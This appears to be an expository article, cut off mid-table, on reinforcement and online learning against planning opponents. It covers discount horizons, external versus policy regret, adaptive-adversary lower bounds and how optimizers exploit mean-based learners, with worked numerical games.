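# Can a learner assume that consequences arrive soon when other agents plan ahead?

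## What it means to assume that consequences arrive soon

A system that learns by acting must work out which of its actions led to which results. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial, error and numerical reward, this is called the credit-assignment problem. It gets harder as results take longer to appear, because every round in between adds another possible cause. Most learning systems simplify the problem by looking for an action's effects only, or mainly, in the rounds just after it. They rely on the short-range assumption that effects appear within a short time.

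Assuming that consequences arrive soon can fail badly when the environment contains other agents who plan. A trading partner, a deceptive user or another AI system may be able to delay a consequence until the learner has stopped looking for it. "Opponent" is a better word for such an agent than "adversary", the usual term in the technical literature, because the agent need not be hostile; its behaviour only has to respond to the learner's. Most of what theorists know about learning against opponents comes from game theory and from online learning, the study of algorithms that make decisions round by round as data arrive. Their results concern algorithms and their losses, so any conclusion about which prior beliefs an AI system should have is an inference from those results.

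### Short range in statistics and in learning systems

The phrase resembles "short-range dependence", a term from the study of time series that is also called short memory. Let c(k) be the autocovariance of a series at lag k, which measures how strongly its value now varies together with its value k steps later. The series has short memory if the sum of the absolute values of c(k) over all lags is finite. This sum is finite if c(k) halves at each step, but infinite if c(k) shrinks like 1/√k. *Fourier Representations of Spectral Densities in Long-Memory Processes* (2026) gives an infinite sum as the weakest rigorous definition of long memory of this kind, and notes that short-memory correlations often decay exponentially. Statisticians have not settled on one definition. *On α-covariance, long, short and negative memories for sequences of random variables* (2013) mentions a monograph that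 lists eight, three of them central.

A finite sum doesn't set a cut-off, though. A series has short memory in this sense whether its only correlation is at lag 20 or at lag 2,000. The correlations must eventually become small, but a learner has to choose a specific lag beyond which to ignore them.

A learner's horizon is the number of rounds it looks ahead or back when it credits outcomes to actions. In the simplest version, an outcome counts for or against an action only if it occurs within a fixed window of w rounds. Many practical systems relax this cutoff with the "n-step return", which adds up n rewards and then uses the learner's own estimate of everything that follows. Later consequences can affect the action's credit through that estimate, but only if the learner's description of its current situation records that it took the action.

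A discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards more gradually. The learner values a stream of rewards as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, so a reward that comes k rounds later counts for γᵏ of its size. The usual measure of how far ahead the learner looks is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 10 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 100 rounds at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, and at γ = 0.9 they hold about 35% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) measures the horizon more exactly, as the number of rounds that hold all but a fraction ε of the weight. With ε at 5%, the horizon at γ = 0.9 is 29 rounds.

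A designer can also state the assumption directly, as a prior probability distribution over delays, though in practice the prior is often implicit in the credit rule. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) describes the curve that spreads credit over time as encoding a prior belief about when a reward will follow an action. Discount factors also have a probabilistic interpretation, but it concerns when the episode ends. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023), the weight on step h equals the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps. The analysis requires these weights to have a finite sum, which rules out 1/(1+h) and allows 1/h², much as in the statistical definition. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) similarly matches each prior over the risk of termination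 with a discount function. A learner can believe that the episode may end early without believing that effects are quick, although both beliefs reduce the weight on late rewards.

The assumption is hard if it gives longer delays zero probability and soft if it gives them a low but positive probability. Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero, so a learner with a hard assumption will attribute a late loss to something else, however often the loss recurs. Enough evidence can convince a learner with a soft assumption that longer delays occur. Discounting falls between the two because it gives every delay some weight, but that weight is a setting rather than a belief that the learner revises. At γ = 0.9, a loss 20 rounds away counts for 12% of its size, whether the learner has had ten rounds of experience or a million.

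### Why designers make the assumption

Short horizons help when data are scarce. The standard result comes from *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), which considers an agent that estimates a model of its environment from n samples of each action in each state, then plans as if the model were right. Let γ be the discount factor the agent plans with, which may be smaller than γ₀, the one used to judge it. For fixed rewards, let N(γ) be the number of policies (rules that assign an action to each state) that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. Under mild conditions, N(0) is 1, N(γ) never falls as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states and two actions, it grows from 1 to at least 256 of the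 1,024 possible policies. A small γ therefore leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from, which limits how closely it can fit noise in the samples.

Their loss bound makes the trade explicit. With probability at least 1−p, the planner's shortfall from the best policy is at most

Rmax · (γ₀ − γ) / ((1−γ₀)(1−γ)) + (2Rmax / (1−γ)²) · √( log(2|S||A|N(γ)/p) / 2n ),

where Rmax is the largest possible reward. The first term is the price of short-sightedness, and it vanishes as γ approaches γ₀. The second is the price of overfitting: it grows with γ and shrinks as samples accumulate. In experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems, with γ₀ = 0.99 and between 5 and 50 short trajectories of data, the best planning γ could lie below 0.99, and it tended to rise with more data. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replicated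 the pattern. They also plotted the bound itself for problems of this type, and found that it recommends γ = 0 below about 50,000 samples and no reduction at all above 900,000. So the bound gets the direction right and is far too loose to set a horizon with.

In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the learner repeatedly corrects its estimate of a state's value using the next reward and its estimate for the next state. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that basic TD learning with a reduced γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as TD learning with γ₀ and a penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled. The weight of the penalty is (γ₀−γ)/2γ, or 0.05 when γ₀ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9. In the paper's simulated robot-control tasks, a γ of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of data,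 and lower values were generally better with less data. But in small grid worlds, an ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters, with γ left alone, did about as well as lowering γ. A designer who worries about late consequences can therefore get much of the statistical benefit without shortening the horizon. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) adds that planning under a lower discount factor acts like a prior that regularizes some state-action pairs more strongly than others, which may not be what the designer wants.

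Later work has mostly confirmed that long horizons hurt performance. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) tightened the analysis with quantities that describe the structure of the problem, and argued that short horizons may help more when the agent sees only part of the state. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared γ = 0.999 with 0.99 in four widely used algorithms and found the larger value much worse overall, although three of the four did better with it on a simulated swimmer. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a planner searches in a learned model. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks, and at 20 steps performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default depth of 6.

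Assuming that consequences arrive soon can also hurt a learner that has no opponent. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives a toy problem on a line of six positions in which the optimal discounted plan can miss a goal that the agent could have reached. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) moved the rewards for technological progress in the survival game Crafter to the end of each episode. PPO, a standard algorithm, then stayed close to the level of random play at every episode length they tried, from 150 to 1,000 steps. Their motivating case is a podcast recommendation whose effect on a listener's loyalty shows up months later.

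The other main reason for favouring recent actions is stability. Daley and colleagues wrote the TD update in a general form, in which the learner corrects a visited state's value by a weighted sum of the prediction errors that follow. The error i steps later has weight hᵢ, on top of any discounting. They showed that if the weights start at 1 and never increase with i, the estimates converge to the correct values under standard conditions. If the weights increase somewhere, convergence can fail, even in a very simple setting. One example has two states, no rewards (so both true values are zero), a 0.4 chance of staying put and γ = 0.9. If the learner ignores the immediate prediction error and uses only the next one, any initial difference between the two estimates grows without limit, by about 21% with each full-sized expected update.

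This favours recency, but not a sharp cut-off. In a random walk over 19 states, the same researchers compared credit that fades indefinitely with credit that stops after 10 or 20 steps, matched for expected speed of convergence. The truncated versions did worse at large step sizes. However, *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) points out that exponential decay mixes together everything that happened during the delay. The paper's model, based on chains of biochemical reactions, can place credit precisely at a chosen delay, which works well if the delay is known.

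### What changes when someone chooses the delay

In all of this work, the environment alone determines the delay. Fertilizer takes a season to affect the harvest whether or not the farmer keeps records that long, and a farmer who measures the lag over several years can set a sensible horizon. The estimate may be wrong, but nothing pushes the error in a particular direction.

If an opponent knows that the learner looks ten rounds back, it can delay the harm from an action until the eleventh round or later. If the learner then extends its window to 30 rounds, the opponent can move the harm to round 40. Past delays are no longer a sample from a fixed distribution, because the opponent can choose the next delay based on what the learner has concluded from them. The reasons for using short horizons don't address this problem. The regularization results concern how much data the learner has, and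 the convergence results concern the arithmetic of its updates. Lefebvre and Durand state that a designer can safely treat recommendation as a series of one-shot choices if the outcomes of future recommendations don't depend on current ones, but a planning opponent violates that condition.

A small game shows how assuming that consequences arrive soon can hurt a learner. In each round the learner chooses "accept" or "refuse". Accepting gives the learner +1 at once, but the opponent takes 3 from it exactly 20 rounds later, so the delay d is 20. Refusing gives 0 and triggers nothing. Each acceptance is a net loss of 2, so a learner that could see both effects would always refuse.

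Suppose the learner has a window of w = 10 rounds, keeps no record of older choices, and starts by accepting at random in half the rounds, independently each time. The window starts with the action being evaluated, and the losses that land in it come from choices made 11 to 20 rounds before that action. These losses average 1.5 a round, or 15 over the window, whichever action the learner has just taken. The other nine choices in the window bring in 4.5 on average. The learner therefore records an average total of 1 + 4.5 − 15 = −9.5 after accepting and 4.5 − 15 = −10.5 after refusing, so accepting looks better by 1.

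More data makes the learner more confident that accepting is better. As it accepts more often, the background loss rises towards 3 a round, and the totals move to −20 after accepting and −21 after refusing, so the gap between them is still 1. The learner settles on accepting and loses 2 a round. It sees the losses every round but has no sign that its own acceptances cause them. This argument assumes that choices 20 rounds apart are independent during the learning phase. A learner that played one action in long unbroken runs would start to see the losses follow the acceptances.

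A learner that discounts future rewards avoids the later loss only if it is patient enough. At γ = 0.9, it multiplies the loss of 3 by about 0.12, which gives about 0.36. This is less than the immediate gain of 1, so the learner accepts even if it knows exactly how the game works. It declines only if γ is above about 0.947, an effective horizon of about 19 rounds, and an opponent that can choose a longer delay can make it accept again.

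### Kinds of opponent and kinds of regret

How bad this can get depends on what the opponent is able to respond to. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, set out the definitions that most later work uses. In round t the learner picks an action xₜ and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, given by a function fₜ that may take the learner's whole history of actions as its input. (The payoffs of the accept/refuse game fit this scale if the loss is one quarter of 1 minus the payoff.)

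An opponent is oblivious if the loss depends only on the current action:

fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) = fₜ(x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁, xₜ) for every pair of histories.

Such an opponent can still be malicious and can change the losses from round to round, but it cannot make anyone pay later for something done now. Against it the short-range assumption is true in the strictest form possible. An adaptive opponent has no such restriction and may respond to everything the learner has ever done. Between these two stands the m-memory-bounded opponent, whose response depends only on the current action and the m before it:

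fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) = fₜ(x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋ₘ₋₁, xₜ₋ₘ, …, xₜ).

An oblivious opponent has memory m = 0. A cost for switching between actions requires m = 1, and the opponent in the accept/refuse game requires m = 20. An opponent of this type cannot respond to an action it no longer remembers, so the delay d is at most m. For such opponents, assuming a hard horizon means assuming that the opponent's memory is no longer than the learner's window.

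The choice of opponent also decides what it means to have learned well. Theorists measure a learner by its regret, the gap between its loss and that of some alternative, and the alternative is usually the best single action played throughout. Write Xₜ for the actions that the learner actually plays and E for the average over its random choices. External regret over T rounds is

max over y of E[ Σₜ ( fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ) ].

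The second term swaps in the action y for the current round only and leaves the earlier history as it was, so the opponent goes on reacting to what the learner really did. Against an oblivious opponent that is harmless. Against an adaptive one, as Arora and colleagues object, the comparison describes a situation that could never occur: the learner would have to play y in secret while the opponent responded to something else. They proposed policy regret instead:

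E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

Here the opponent responds to y from the start. For oblivious opponents the two measures coincide. In the accept/refuse game they point in opposite directions, as the totals over 1,000 rounds make clear (in units of payoff, with the last 20 penalties falling after the end):

| Learner | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
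| Always accepts | −1,940 | 0 | 1,940 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The learner that loses nearly 2,000 has zero external regret. If it had refused in any one round, with the opponent's behaviour held fixed, it would have given up 1 without avoiding any penalty, because the penalty due in that round was already set. Arora and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that an algorithm can do well on this measure by "learning how to make its competitors look bad." In this game, external regret equals the number of refusals. Many online learning algorithms guarantee that their average external regret shrinks to zero, so here they must end up accepting in almost every round.

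Policy regret counts delayed losses, but it is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do so against every adaptive opponent, and their positive results require the opponent's memory to be bounded.

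## The view that no such assumption survives an unrestricted planner

The impossibility proof, which is only a few lines long, is the best reason to doubt that anyone can justify the short-range assumption in general. An opponent that can respond to anything the learner has ever done can make the learner's first move determine every later loss, so by the second round nothing the learner could find out would help it.

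### A penalty for the first move

Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner, some adaptive opponent makes the learner's policy regret grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds T. This regret is measured against the best constant action.

To prove it, note that the learner picks its first action before it has any data. Whatever its algorithm, there is some action y that it picks first with probability p > 0, and if it has k actions, p is at least 1/k for the likeliest of them. Let the opponent charge nothing in round 1, and from round 2 onwards let the loss be

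fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) = 1 if x₁ = y, and 0 otherwise.

With probability p the learner loses 1 in each of the remaining T−1 rounds, so its expected loss is p(T−1). Playing any single action other than y in every round gives zero loss, so the policy regret is p(T−1), which is linear in T. The external regret is zero because in every round the loss is the same for all the actions the learner could choose at that point.

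Suppose the learner has 10 actions, chooses its first one uniformly at random, and plays 10,000 rounds. With probability p = 0.1, it opens with the action that leads to a loss of 9,999, and otherwise it loses nothing. Its expected loss is therefore 0.1 × 9,999, or about 1,000, compared with 0 for a learner that always plays one of the other nine actions.

The learner does worse if the opponent instead spares only the opening move the learner is least likely to choose and punishes the other nine. The same learner's expected loss is then about 8,999, while always playing the spared action still incurs no loss. Spreading the first move over more actions reduces the expected loss in the original construction but increases it in this one.

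This opponent barely plans. It only has to remember one fact and know the probability of each first move the learner might make. It doesn't need to observe how the learner updates.

### An opponent that copies the algorithm

The second construction of Arora and colleagues requires the opponent to know far more about the learner, but it has no irreversible step. It targets EXP3, a popular algorithm for choosing among k actions when the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. EXP3 keeps a weight for each action and draws its next action with probabilities based on the weights. After each round it lowers the weight of the action it played, by more if the loss was large or the action was improbable. Past actions and losses determine these probabilities, so an opponent that watches the game can compute them. The opponent then sets the loss of each action j equal to pⱼ,ₜ, the probability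 that EXP3 gives it in round t.

Arora and colleagues state, without giving a proof, that EXP3's probabilities converge to uniform and that its loss grows linearly, while the loss of any constant action doesn't. The linear growth is easy to check, because EXP3's expected loss in each round is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/k when there are k actions. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, its expected loss is at least 1,000.

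Playing the same action every round leads to a small total loss because of how EXP3 updates its weights. In the simplest version of EXP3, playing an action multiplies its weight by exp(−η × loss / probability), where η is a small learning rate. Here the loss equals the probability, so each play shrinks the weight by the same factor, exp(−η). If the learner stuck to one action from the start, the opponent's copy of EXP3 would give that action less and less probability, and the learner's loss would fall with it. At a typical η for a problem of this size, about 0.007, the total loss over 10,000 rounds is roughly 15.

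EXP3 never learns that staying with one action lowers its loss, because it attributes each loss to the action of the same round and the benefit of staying builds up slowly. Starting from equal probabilities, a learner that kept playing one action would see its loss per round halve after a little over 100 rounds and fall almost to zero after several hundred. EXP3's guarantee on external regret still holds, since it covers adaptive opponents, so by that measure the algorithm is performing as promised.

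### Games with many steps, and opponents with little memory

Both constructions concern a single choice made repeatedly. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends the barrier to Markov games, in which the two sides' joint actions determine the next state. The learner picks a policy for each episode of H steps, and the opponent may choose its own policy based on every policy the learner has used so far.

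The proof follows the 2012 argument. The opponent identifies the policy that the learner is most likely to open with, which the learner chooses with probability p. If the learner opens with that policy, the opponent plays a damaging policy in every episode. Otherwise, it plays a benign one. With probability p, policy regret therefore grows linearly in the number of episodes, while external regret is again zero. But p can be tiny when there are many policies. Ten states, ten steps and two actions allow 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and a learner could spread its first choice over all of them. The opponent can avoid this problem by playing the benign policy after only one opening policy and the damaging policy after any other.

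Limiting the opponent's memory makes learning possible in the simpler setting of repeated single choices, but Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that it isn't enough in Markov games. In one of their lower bounds, the opponent ignores the learner and switches among L policies from episode to episode, in an arbitrary order and without revealing which one it is using. For a game built from S basic states with A actions for the learner, regret is at least of order √(T(SA/L)^L), where T now counts episodes. With S = L = 20 and A = 2, the factor (SA/L)^L is 2²⁰, so the learner may need about a million episodes, up to constants, before the bound falls below a fixed share of T.

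That difficulty disappears if the opponent's response depends only on the learner's current policy and the response rule never changes, but another remains. The opponent can reward one secret policy and give nothing for any other. Each failure rules out only the policy that was tried, so the learner has to try them one at a time, and its regret is at least of the order of T or the number of policies, whichever is smaller. With five states, five steps and two actions, there are 2²⁵ policies, or about 34 million. Seeing the opponent's policy after every episode doesn't help, because the learner needs to know how the opponent would have responded to policies it didn't play.

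Memory can make the search even longer if the learner is compared with the best sequence of actions rather than the best single action. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, describe an opponent that looks at the last m actions, including the current one, and imposes the full loss unless they match a secret code. With two actions, finding the code takes about 2ᵐ rounds, which is over a million for m = 20.

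These barriers come from the difficulty of search. In the two Markov games, choices in one episode do not affect the payoff of the next, so looking further ahead would not help a learner. The barriers suggest that a forgetful opponent is not always an easy one, but they have little bearing on how far back a learner should look.

An opponent with a short memory may still punish a move indefinitely, because it can use its own moves as reminders. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* that an opponent who sees only the last m outcomes could remember the first round indefinitely by repeating a "reminder" action every m rounds, just before the previous reminder drops out of view. One round of memory can be enough. If an opponent punishes the learner whenever the learner played y or the opponent itself punished in the previous round,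 a single play of y brings punishment for the rest of the game.

The 2012 definition of bounded memory rules out such opponents because it requires the loss to depend only on the learner's own recent actions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, consider that requirement too restrictive for repeated games, where players naturally respond to each other's moves. They show that this kind of note-keeping can make low regret impossible even when strategies depend only on the previous round. Their positive results assume that the influence of older history fades exponentially. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also restricts the opponents, considering those that apply one fixed rule to the learner's last m policies.

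### Good scores and uninformative data

The first lesson, familiar from the accept/refuse game, is that a learner can have zero external regret while an opponent exploits it. A learner that minimizes external regret can also do badly without a malicious opponent. Liu and colleagues show this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When both players minimize external regret, their average play converges to mutual defection, which earns each player 0.2 a round in Liu and colleagues' version. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, each earns 0.6. Tit-for-tat has linear external regret, so a designer who selected algorithms by that measure would reject it.

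Policy regret corrects the fault only relative to the alternatives it compares the learner with. Malik and colleagues give a game with two actions, each of which has a loss of 1 if the learner also played it in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A learner that repeats one action over T rounds has a total loss of T−1. It has no policy regret against constant actions, because repeating the other action would have led to the same loss, but alternating between the two would have led to no loss.

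A learner also cannot tell from its data whether its first move was a mistake. Suppose it opened with y and has lost 1 in every round since. An opponent that imposes a loss of 1 from round 2 onwards, whatever the learner does, would have produced the same record. Against that opponent the learner made no mistake, but against the opponent in the theorem its first move caused a loss of 9,999. The observations in the learner's window cannot distinguish the two opponents, and neither can a complete record, because the game has only one first round.

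One inference from the theorem is that experience may never correct even a soft short-range assumption. Both explanations of the losses predict the same observations, so Bayesian updating doesn't change their relative probability. The same is true if the learner started with a harmless action and has lost nothing since, because it might be in a safe environment or might have narrowly avoided a trap. Softening the assumption helps only if the data contain some evidence of the opponent's behaviour.

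### What it takes to single out short horizons

The theorem applies to every learner, so it gives no reason to prefer one horizon to another. In the ten-action example, suppose one learner has a window of 10 rounds and another remembers everything and plans to the last round. If both open at random, each has an expected loss of 999.9. The far-sighted learner can't protect itself by choosing its opening move more carefully, because for every opening move there is an opponent that punishes it.

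The theorem doesn't depend on an opponent that responds to the learner. Blocki and colleagues describe a game in which, if both players make a particular move at the same time, the game enters a state that rewards the learner in every round from then on. If the learner stops making its move, it may miss its only chance to enter that state, but if it keeps making the move and the opponent never makes its own, it gives up a better payoff. No learner can guarantee low regret in this game, even against an opponent that ignores its moves. Blocki and colleagues include the example for completeness and don't regard it as surprising or novel. In this game, as in the 2012 theorem, the damage comes from a mistake that the learner can't undo, so environments that allow recovery need separate treatment.

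Anyone who assumes that consequences arrive soon must still exclude some opponents and justify excluding them. The same burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that a long horizon is safe.

To show that short horizons are worse, one needs an opponent that a learner with a longer horizon could have handled. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, supply a suitable kind of opponent. They prove that, against some opponents with short memories, any play that keeps external regret low must have high policy regret, and the reverse. In a version with a memory of m = 2, the learner can "hold" or "take". Holding pays ½ if the learner also held in the previous two rounds. Taking after two holds pays 1. Everything else pays nothing. Over 9,000 rounds, leaving aside the first two, the totals are:

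| Play | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0 |
| Hold, hold, take, repeated | 3,000 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Always take | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |

Each time the learner takes after a run of holds, it earns an extra ½ but loses ½ in each of the next two rounds. To stay close to the best total, it must take only rarely, but then its external regret grows by ½ in almost every round.

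What the learner does here depends on its horizon. A learner that judges each action by the payoff of the same round finds that taking yields twice as much as holding whenever either yields anything. It drifts towards taking every time, and its payoff falls towards zero. A learner that also counts the next two rounds records an average of 0.25 after taking and 0.875 after holding while it is still choosing at random, so it learns to hold.

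Three rounds are enough in that game. The accept/refuse game extends the point to any horizon, because the opponent can set the delay d just beyond the learner's window w. So for every fixed window, some opponent exploits it that a longer window would have exposed. This claim is narrower than the 2012 theorem, but it is the one that counts against a hard short-range assumption.

Real opponents may not behave like this. Arora and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper that an opponent usually wants to increase its own payoff, not the learner's regret. They show that if both players use "stable" algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other side's last few moves barely changes what it does next. Two standard methods, EXP3 and multiplicative weights, are stable. Nguyen-Tang and Arora similarly argue that an opponent gains nothing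 by responding in arbitrary ways to nearly identical policies, although this makes the opponent hard to learn about.

Self-interest protects the learner less than this suggests. In the accept/refuse game the opponent takes 3 for every 1 it gives, so if it gains what the learner loses, a selfish opponent would delay the penalty. The 2018 guarantee excludes such behaviour by assuming that the opponent is a stable learner, which adjusts gradually to what has happened. The guarantee doesn't cover an optimizer, an opponent that knows the learner's algorithm and plans its whole sequence of moves against that algorithm.

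## How a planner profits from a learner that follows past averages

Even without an irreversible first move, an optimizer can profit just by choosing the order of its moves in an ordinary repeated game, where each round's payoffs depend only on that round's two moves. Many standard learning algorithms are vulnerable to this because they track how much each action has earned so far but not when it earned it.

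### Learners that follow the averages

Braverman and colleagues defined mean-based learners in a 2018 paper on auctions, and *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) applied the definition to two-player games in general. Let T be the number of rounds, and let δ be a small number that shrinks towards zero as T grows. For each action i, let Sᵢ be the total payoff the learner would have received by playing i in every round so far, given the moves the optimizer actually made. A learner is mean-based if it plays i with probability at most δ whenever Sᵢ is more than δT below the total for some other action.

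The best-known example is multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(ηSᵢ), where η is a learning rate. At η = 0.05, an action whose total is 20 below the highest gets 37% of the leading action's probability, and one that is 100 below gets 0.7%. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm therefore meets the definition with δ = 0.01. Multiplicative weights requires the payoff that every action would have received in each round. EXP3 doesn't require this and is also mean-based. So is follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals and plays the action with the highest result.

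These algorithms have low external regret. They weight early rounds as much as recent ones, so the totals they use don't record the order of payoffs. An action that yielded 1 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and −1 in each of the next 5,000 has the same total as one that alternated between 1 and −1 throughout.

The optimizer knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's algorithm. Its usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value V, the most it can earn per round by committing openly to one strategy, possibly a random mix of moves, to which the other side best responds. If the learner is indifferent between two responses, V is calculated as if it picks the one the optimizer prefers. Repeating the same mix every round works like such a commitment, because a learner with low external regret eventually settles on the best response to it. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the optimizer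 can earn arbitrarily close to V per round against any such learner. They then ask whether it can earn more.

### Building a record and spending it

Their example is a game in which the optimizer chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second. In the original, the learner's payoff for Left against Top is √δ, which is 0.1 when δ = 0.01.

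| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom, which gives it 2. It can't get this by openly committing to a strategy. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 a round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, the optimizer averages at most 0 however the learner responds. The most it can get by committing, its Stackelberg value, is therefore 0, which it can secure by always playing Top.

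Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the last 5,000, and that the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The table below shows the totals.

| Rounds played | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next move | Optimizer has earned | Learner has earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 250 | −2,500 | 0 | Left | 0 | 250 |
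| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left | 0 | 500 |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 7,500 | −2,000 | −2,500 | 0 | Right | 4,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | (end) | 9,000 | 0 |

In the first half, Left builds up a good record and Mid a terrible one. After the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left's lead disappears in 500 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply, but its total rises by 1 a round, so erasing its deficit of 5,000 takes the whole second half. The optimizer therefore collects 2 a round for 4,500 rounds, for a total of 9,000, or 0.9T. In general it earns about (1 − √δ)T, which approaches T as δ shrinks.

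Multiplicative weights limits the damage only slightly better than a learner that always plays the action with the highest past total. At η = 0.05, the optimizer gives up about 290 at the start, before the learner has settled on Left, and about 55 near the end, when Mid's total is close to Right's. The optimizer still earns about 8,660 in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

The plan works because a mean-based learner plays the best response to the average of the optimizer's past moves. In this game, Right is the best response when Bottom makes up between 9% and 50% of those moves. During the second half, the optimizer always plays Bottom, but Bottom's share of its past moves only rises from 0 to 50%.

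An optimizer that uses this schedule needs a fairly good idea of when the interaction will stop. If the game continued past round 10,000, Mid would have the highest total, and the optimizer would lose 2 a round by playing Bottom. If it went back to Top, it would still lose 2 a round for 45,000 rounds, because Left's total would be 4,500 below Right's and would recover by only 0.1 a round.

The learner finishes this game with 0, so the optimizer's profit does not come from the learner's loss. The learner would also have earned 0 by always playing Mid or always playing Right, so its external regret is zero. But in each of the 4,500 rounds in which it played Right, it would have earned 1 by playing Mid. Swap regret measures this kind of missed gain, and Deng and colleagues prove that a learner that keeps its swap regret low holds the optimizer to V.

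Deng and colleagues built their game to make a point, but the same thing can happen in auctions. Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract nearly all the value that trade creates, which is more than it could get from a buyer who plans. Patient buyers can also manipulate a seller that learns its prices from their bids, to their own advantage.

### Where the learner goes wrong

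The two-phase plan works even though the learner's totals include every past round. Giving the learner a complete transcript would make no difference if it still chose by the totals.

The learner's own moves don't have delayed effects either, because the optimizer fixed its schedule in advance and switches to Bottom in round 5,001 whatever the learner has done. The optimizer is therefore an oblivious opponent, so the short-range assumption holds and the learner's policy regret is zero, like its external regret.

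The learner wrongly treats past rounds as a fair sample of future ones. The optimizer chose its first 5,000 moves to influence the learner's averages, and it planned to play differently once those averages had shifted. The delay in this game is between the optimizer's moves and the learner's reaction, and the learner causes it by giving every past round equal weight.

A shorter memory sometimes protects the learner against this, but a longer horizon does not. Suppose a learner plays whichever action did best over the last 100 rounds. After the optimizer switches to Bottom, the learner moves to Right within about 10 rounds and to Mid after about 50. With the same schedule, the optimizer now earns about 80 and then loses 2 a round for 4,950 rounds, for a total of about −9,800. Forgetting doesn't always help, though, because an optimizer that knew about the window would choose a different schedule,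 and a window has its own weakness, as in the accept/refuse game.

For a designer choosing a system's prior beliefs, this implies that getting the delays right isn't enough. A prior over delays describes how long the system's own actions take to have effects. The two-phase plan exploits the learner's beliefs about the optimizer, so it would defeat even a mean-based learner with accurate beliefs about delays.

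### Games in which the plan fails

Deng and colleagues prove that in a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value V by an amount proportional to the number of rounds T. Low external regret guarantees the learner almost as much as its best single response to the optimizer's average play would earn, so the optimizer can average at most about V per round.

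The same cap applies if the learner has only two actions. Replacing every play of the first action with the second gives the same sequence as always playing the second, so low external regret limits what the learner could gain from that change. The same holds for replacing the second with the first, and swapping both at once gains the sum of the two. The game above needs a third action because the learner plays Right while Mid's average payoff recovers.

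The cap limits only what the optimizer gains, so the learner can still end up badly off. The accept/refuse game has two actions and becomes constant-sum if the opponent gains whatever the learner loses. If we treat it as an ordinary repeated game in which the opponent decides each round whether to take 3, accepting always gives the learner 1 more than refusing. An opponent that openly commits to taking 3 every round therefore gains 2 a round. This is the Stackelberg value, and the opponent gains the same amount in the original game from a learner that has settled on accepting. In the original game, the learner could have stopped the penalties by refusing from the start, but the round-by-round description leaves out that option.

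Following the averages can even protect a learner. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, give a game in which the optimizer chooses A or B and the learner chooses one of three actions:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
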